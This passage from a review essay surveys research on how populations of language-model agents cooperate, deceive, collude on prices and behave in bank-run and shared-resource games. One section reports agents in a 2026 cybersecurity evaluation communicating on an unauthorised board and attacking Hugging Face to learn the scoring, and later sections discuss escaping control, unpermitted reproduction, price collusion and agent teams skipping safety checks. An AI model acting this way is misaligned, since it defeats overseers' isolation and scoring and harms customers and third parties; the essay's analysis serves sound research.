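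The labels can also mislead because agents labelled aggressive may cooperate. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and rewrite its own strategies, aggressive agents that started in the majority took over in 59% of runs instead of 12%. The rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points per round against one another, out of 3 for full cooperation, while the original ones earned 1. The aggressive agents became more successful largely by becoming more cooperative, so competition had selected for cooperative conduct even though their instructions were still aggressive.

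### Small groups and large ones

All the games in that table have two players. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models and tell it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users tend to copy others whose agents earned more, and occasionally change their choices at random. The agents play in anonymous groups of 4 or 64, and see only how many others cooperated in the last round.

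The researchers ran 2,000 generations of three games. In the public-goods game, agents pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective-risk game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half of its members contribute. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

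| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The public-goods game doubles each contribution of 1 and splits it equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributing loses more in the larger group. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of such users, and those groups do very well. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of such users.

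Selection in this simulation is weak. If a user meets someone whose agent earned more by a tenth of the possible range, the user copies that person with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 50% if the two agents had earned the same. Large groups can therefore reach the poor outcome without intense competition, but it may take a long time. If users reconsidered once a month, 2,000 generations would take about 167 years. Willis and colleagues present their results as showing where imitation leads, and they don't forecast how soon. The simulation also leaves out reputation and communication, which they suggest large systems of agents will need.

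### Generations that learn from the survivors

An early experiment let strategies change from one generation to the next. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents take turns giving part of their resources to one another, with each gift doubling in value for the recipient. Donors could see how generous the recipient and its earlier partners had been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own versions and joined the next generation. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models, all now old.

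Groups of GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous over time. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three runs but not in two others. Those two runs began with average gifts of 44% and 47% of a donor's resources, while the other three began with 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses when initial generosity is below some threshold, as in the honest/deceptive game.

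This suggests path dependence but does not establish it. If initial generosity had no effect, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed. The runs also differ in many other ways, because the models sample their words at random.

Selection may not have been the main cause of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The second term of the Price equation covers such changes between a system and its successors. If that term is large, the tendencies of the model that writes the next generation can matter more than which agents survive, and a calculation that assumes fixed types would leave this effect out.

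### Does selection reward deception or cooperation?

Selection does not always lead to deception or always reward cooperation. The limit argument works only if nearly every starting mix of agents ends as a deceptive population, and none of the replicator results for two-player games supports this. At most, an all-deceptive population is one of several stable states, as in the prisoner's dilemma between agents that read each other's code. But selection does not reward cooperation in CoopEval's plain games or in groups of 64.

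The best predictor of the outcome seems to be whether an agent can stop cooperating with a particular cheat. Deceptive and aggressive agents usually lose in repeated two-player games, where this is possible, unless accidents make cheats hard to identify. Cheats do well in the apple game and in large anonymous groups because agents can't withdraw cooperation from them alone. For a real system of AI agents, it would therefore help to know whether an agent can refuse to deal with one that has cheated it, and whether it can tell cheating from error.

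There is much less evidence about deception than about cooperation. CoopEval and the studies of aggressive and selfish agents mostly measure defection, which can be open. Only the persona and open-source studies include a deceptive type, and in both its instructions stay fixed. A much better test would let deceivers vary how often they lie and pass on the rates that worked, because that population could produce the careful liar that Harris's model allows for.

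Even a stable cooperative population could be bad for people, because the games include payoffs only for the agents or the users they represent. If two sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, they are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma sense, but the sellers' customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion, as do Vallinder and Hughes.

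## How agents behave before, or without, reaching equilibrium

Replicator calculations hold each type of agent fixed, so they leave out what agents learn about one another while they play. That learning matters because a pricing or trading agent may do most of its good or harm in its first few hundred interactions. Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents reach an equilibrium in that time, though part of the disagreement is about what counts as an equilibrium.

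### A proof that agents approach equilibrium

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, ICLR 2026) proves that agents will eventually play almost as game theory predicts if they use Bayes' rule to update their forecasts of how others will play, and if their plans in time come close to the best response to those forecasts. Instead of calculating the best response every time, an agent can pick one guess about its opponent at random, with likelier guesses picked more often, and respond to that guess. Kang thinks this is closer to how language models choose.

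The theorem concerns games that repeat forever. For any margin $\varepsilon$, however small, play almost surely reaches a point after which it always stays within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The distance between two patterns of play, $\mu$ and $\nu$, is

$$d(\mu,\nu)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,\sup_{E_t}\,|\mu(E_t)-\nu(E_t)|,$$

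where $E_t$ is any event in the next $t$ rounds. Because of the factor $2^{-t}$, two patterns that match for ten rounds and then have nothing in common are less than 0.001 apart. The nearby equilibrium can also be a different one at each later point. So the theorem guarantees that play over the next few rounds will look like equilibrium play, which is weaker than settling on one equilibrium for good.

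Reaching equilibrium can take arbitrarily long. The theorem also requires that agents' initial beliefs not rule out what their opponents actually do, and that everyone see every move. It excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where simpler learners can cycle or become chaotic.

A repeated game usually has many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't predict which one agents will approach. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner loses 5. With a 75% chance of another round after each one, two players who cooperate until someone defects expect 12 points each, while a player who defects at once gets 5, so steady cooperation is an equilibrium. Steady defection is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with a defector loses 5 points.

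Kang tested the theory on pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, in five games with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds each. In four of the games, the moves in rounds 190 to 200 always matched some equilibrium, even with the model's reasoning switched off. But this test is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success, so two players choosing at random would score 50%.

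In a harder test, Kang described a particular cooperative plan, told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it, and measured how often they carried it out. The plain model never followed the plan in those last rounds, and neither did a version that first predicted its opponent's next move. Another version used planning software to choose the opponent's likely strategy from a short list and simulate its own options against it. This version matched the plan at least 99.5% of the time, but its score fell to between 73% and 79% when agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results.

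This is good evidence that a planning procedure can sustain cooperation once someone has suggested it, but much weaker evidence that ordinary language-model agents have the abilities the theorem requires.

### Agents that cooperate instead of competing

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents running on Gemini Pro tend to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium. In one of the paper's games, agents bid for shares of a resource, and each agent's share is proportional to its bid. If two agents both value the whole resource at 2, the Nash equilibrium of a single round is for each to bid 0.5, which gives each a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but its net gain is 0.9. Such low bids are hard to sustain, because either agent could increase its net gain to about 1.21 by raising its bid to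 0.35 while the other still bids 0.1.

The agents learned to bid low, but their prompt recommended it. The prompt explained that everyone would save money if all bids fell by the same factor, and advised agents to signal cooperation and punish anyone who exploited them. When the prompt instead instructed agents to maximize profit in the current round only, they converged to the Nash equilibrium. With a plainer prompt to maximize total profit over many rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

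The other game is a form of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total affects the price. Its payoffs match those of two producers who sell at a price of 15 minus their total output. At the one-round equilibrium, each produces 5 and the price is 5. In the run that Yao and colleagues describe in detail, both agents started there, and one cut its output to 4 in the second round. By the fifth round both were producing 3.75, which maximises their joint profit. The price would then be 7.5, which is 50% higher than at the equilibrium. Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but their measure of welfare includes only the agents, not customers.

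The cooperation didn't last until the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent went back to maximising its own profit. Yao and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula in which the weight an agent puts on others' profits falls as the rounds run out. But that formula can't produce the full weight they measured in round 5, so it describes how cooperation ends better than how it begins.

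### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent can also choose a cooperative action out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* by changing the payoffs and checking whether behaviour changed with them. In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the group contributes less than its target of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with probability $p$.

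If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, the group reaches it and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability $1-p$, for an average of 36 when the risk $p$ is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does best to contribute nothing when the risk is below 50%, and just enough to reach the target when it is above 50%. When there is no risk, any contribution lowers the contributor's payoff.

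Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. The table shows the average contribution per player when all six players ran on the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt used more neutral wording and stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
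| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was nothing to protect. Neutral wording alone had little effect on this, but stating the goal changed it for three of them. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Several models correctly identified, in separate questions, which choice earned more at each level of risk, but kept contributing the same amount.

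A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying after the outcome is certain. Huynh and colleagues placed a model among five scripted partners who never contributed, so the target was out of reach from the start. After the history of moves had made this certain, Qwen3-235B still paid in an average of 12.1 units per game, and Grok 4.20 paid 11.1.

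Six players who each contribute 20 units are in a Nash equilibrium at 90% risk but not at 10% risk, where each would gain by stopping. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units at both levels, so anyone who tested it only at high risk might conclude that it had found the equilibrium.

### What could reconcile these results

The three studies conflict less than they appear to from their abstracts. Kang counts cooperation as equilibrium play if the prospect of future rounds can sustain it, while Yao and colleagues compare their agents with the equilibrium of a single round. The same low bids could therefore count as convergence in Kang's study and as a failure to converge in Yao's.

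The conditions also differ in ways that should affect behaviour. Kang's game has no known last round, whereas Yao's agents knew when the bidding would end. Reasoning backward from a known end undermines cooperation. Kang's theorem also requires agents to see each other's moves. When Yao and colleagues showed larger groups only the total, the agents behaved erratically, even though that was enough to work out their own payoffs. Cooperation also broke down suddenly when one agent stood to gain much more from the resource than the other.

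Huynh and colleagues' results are harder to fit with Kang's. An agent whose plans approach the best response has to change them when the payoffs change enough, and most of these models didn't. Ten rounds may be too few for that kind of learning. But the models could have avoided the wasted contributions without predicting anyone's future behaviour, so it isn't clear that more time to learn about opponents would have helped.

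### Pricing algorithms that take centuries to learn

Pricing experiments show the time before equilibrium more clearly, because researchers can count the periods. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines the best-known experiment, in which Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two firms set prices by Q-learning. Q-learning estimates how much each price will earn after each pair of recent prices, and usually chooses the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but less often as time passes.

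In the market Calvano and colleagues studied, one-round competition leads to a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly would charge about 1.93. The pricing algorithms ended with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, which would make the high prices a stable form of collusion.

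The algorithms took between 400,000 and several million periods to reach these prices. 400,000 periods would take about 1,100 years if firms changed prices once a day, or about nine months if they changed them every minute. Much of the delay comes from the random experiments. In a typical setting, each algorithm still chooses at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods, so its rival has nothing stable to learn from.

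The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales too long to matter to the firm's objective. In the experiment, each period's profit counts for 5% less than the previous period's, so profits after the first 100 periods make up only 0.6% of that objective. To collude, the firms must also start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which looks more like an explicit cartel agreement than independent learning.

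Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that the algorithms learn to punish. In a simpler version with two possible prices, they found that many high prices didn't depend on reward and punishment, and that other strategies could produce the same pattern after a forced price cut. They cite other research in which prices became competitive when the algorithm also accounted for what unchosen prices would have earned. Firms could shorten the wait by training algorithms in a simulation first, but den Boer and colleagues cite another study in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved from training to the market.

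Real markets provide some evidence in the other direction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with a single local rival. Margins rose when both stations used pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that pricing software can soften competition in practice, although it doesn't show that the software learned to do so by the slow process in the experiment.

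### Language models change the speed and the outcome

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, study a harsher market, where two firms sell the same product and all customers buy from the cheaper one. The one-round equilibrium price is close to cost. They first paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 markets without an algorithm called UCB, but two UCB learners paired with each other kept prices near the ceiling.

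The time the competitive markets took to settle depended on whether the algorithms could work out what they would have earned at other prices. The calendar times below assume that both firms change prices once an hour or once a minute.

| Algorithms that can work this out | Periods to reach competitive prices | Hourly prices | Prices every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | under 10,000 | under 14 months | under a week |
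| one | about 50,000 | 6 years | 5 weeks |
| neither | about 600,000 | 68 years | 14 months |

Language models adapt much faster, and in these simulations they profited from this. A language model could undercut a slow learner that was still pricing well above cost and take its customers. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could evaluate every price. The equilibrium analysis of this market predicts almost no profit for anyone, so it leaves out the period in which the faster firm earns the most.

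The prices two language models set in competition depended heavily on how Bichler and colleagues set the models up. Agents that saw the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could sustain prices well above cost. Agents that saw only summaries, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices. When agents with different setups competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both could keep their prices above cost without ever settling on fixed ones.

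Pricing agents can collude without being instructed to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Fish and colleagues on whether language models reach high prices when no one intends them to collude. Bichler and colleagues therefore warn that auditors who check only the model and its prompt could miss the features of the setup that keep prices high.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a reason for optimism: high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. Suppose two agents each earn 5 per period at a high price, and either could earn 10 once by undercutting, after which both earn nothing. For an agent that values each period at 90% of the one before, keeping the price high is worth 50. For one that values each period at only 40%, it is worth about 8.3, less than the 10 from undercutting, so that agent undercuts.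 Real firms probably differ in patience, but the mixed markets in Bichler and colleagues' study show that differences between agents don't always restore competition.

### Two kinds of AI in the same bank run

Some market events are over after the first few decisions. In *Ex Machina*, a preliminary paper on the website of the Bank for International Settlements, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) placed AI agents in a game that resembles a bank run. Investors in a mutual fund can take their money out early or wait. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, and the investors who wait bear that loss.

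Suppose a fund has 100 investors with \$1 each, 30 of them are deciding whether to leave, and the fund has to sell \$2 of assets to pay out \$1. The remaining assets will grow by 30%. If nobody leaves, an investor who waits gets \$1.30. If the other 29 leave, the fund has \$42 left for 71 investors, and one who waits gets about 77 cents. Everyone waiting and all 30 leaving are both equilibria for any growth between 0% and 69%.

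An investor who thinks every number of other withdrawals is equally likely should wait only if growth will exceed about 22%. This rule is the many-player version of risk dominance, the property that determined the very long-run outcome in the honest/deceptive game.

Anand and colleagues gave the decision to 30 Q-learning agents and then to language models. The Q-learners settled on one outcome even where the theory allows two. They were much more likely to run when the fund held risky bonds than when it held shares, even under identical economic conditions. The language models behaved the same way with either type of asset. When selling assets was cheap, they withdrew early only where that was efficient, but when it was expensive, they failed to coordinate in a middle range of economic conditions. Models that reasoned step by step generally made the fund less fragile, though their decisions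 varied more from one round to the next.

Both kinds of AI played the same game with the same equilibria, so knowing the equilibria would not have been enough to predict these differences. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators test AI systems in groups, because similar algorithms can all rush to do the same thing, including panic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored,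 rather than to steal the answers.

If each agent, acting on its own, had a 5% chance of attempting something like this, about 60 of the 1,200 would have tried, and chance could not plausibly raise that number to 700. Either most of the agents were already inclined to take part, as copies of one model with similar tasks might be, or they influenced one another. The message board makes influence likely, but the totals fit either explanation. Comparing agents that read the board with similar agents that didn't would be more informative.

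Selection over many generations of competing AI systems isn't needed to explain any of this, since the agents met within one episode and reading a message doesn't change a model's parameters. Selection during training may still explain the agents' motive, because Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model would predict that some agents care strongly about how people score them. Communication could then explain how many of them acted together.

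The replicator equation can describe both imitation and selection, so the distinction between them is not sharp. If agents on a message board copy methods that worked for others, those methods spread by selection, and a generation may last only minutes. But the methods would disappear when the episode ended unless agents stored them somewhere or developers trained later models on records of it.

### Harm that comes from grouping agents

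Groups of agents can do harm even when no type of agent spreads at the expense of another. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

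Suppose, for illustration, that a lone agent checks for a problem 90% of the time, while each member of a team of three checks only 50% of the time because it expects the others to check. If the three decide independently, nobody checks 12.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the lone agent, so the team is less safe.

In the study, group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. These remedies change how the team is organised without changing the agents, so the harm evidently doesn't require agents with bad aims.

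In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A single agent can weigh all the users' interests together, whereas separate agents may each use too much of the resource. Relying on one agent has its own risks, especially if that agent is deceptive.

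One agent's habit can be enough to make a group fail. In the game that Huynh and colleagues studied, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to stop contributing in the last round. Groups that contributed more than they needed to could still reach the target when this happened.

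Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue more generally that systems can each do exactly what their users want and still cause harm together. They imagine competing AI booking systems that reserve restaurant tables nobody will use. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and on a busy evening people can't get a table even though many are empty. Trivedi and colleagues call equilibrium "a moving target" because every system keeps adapting to the others, and they think how groups move between equilibria matters more than any single equilibrium.

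### Could these be early signs of where selection leads?

Someone who accepts the limit argument can reply that selection needs existing behaviors to act on, and that these events show some of them. If teams that skip checks finish more work, companies may copy them without noticing the risk. If agents that investigate how people score them get higher scores, training may strengthen that habit. On this view, the harms from grouping agents and the attack on Hugging Face are the beginning of the process that Hendrycks describes.

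The reply is partly persuasive. In their argument about imperfect control, Müller and colleagues left open whether a system able to escape that control would ever appear. After July 2026, it is hard to doubt that some agents will get around restrictions when they have a reason to. But the argument also requires agents to reproduce without permission, which goes further than getting around restrictions.

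However, agents' early behaviour is a poor guide to how they behave later. The Cournot agents moved away from the one-round equilibrium for five rounds, then started to return as the end approached. Slow pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level for hundreds of thousands of periods before reaching it.

A behaviour is an early sign of selection only if it makes the systems that show it more likely to have successors. The attack on Hugging Face became public, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to train against whatever caused it. Skipping checks may be more likely to spread, because a company can save time on every task and see no harm until something goes wrong. Researchers could test this by recording whether the agent teams that companies keep and expand check their work less than the teams they drop.
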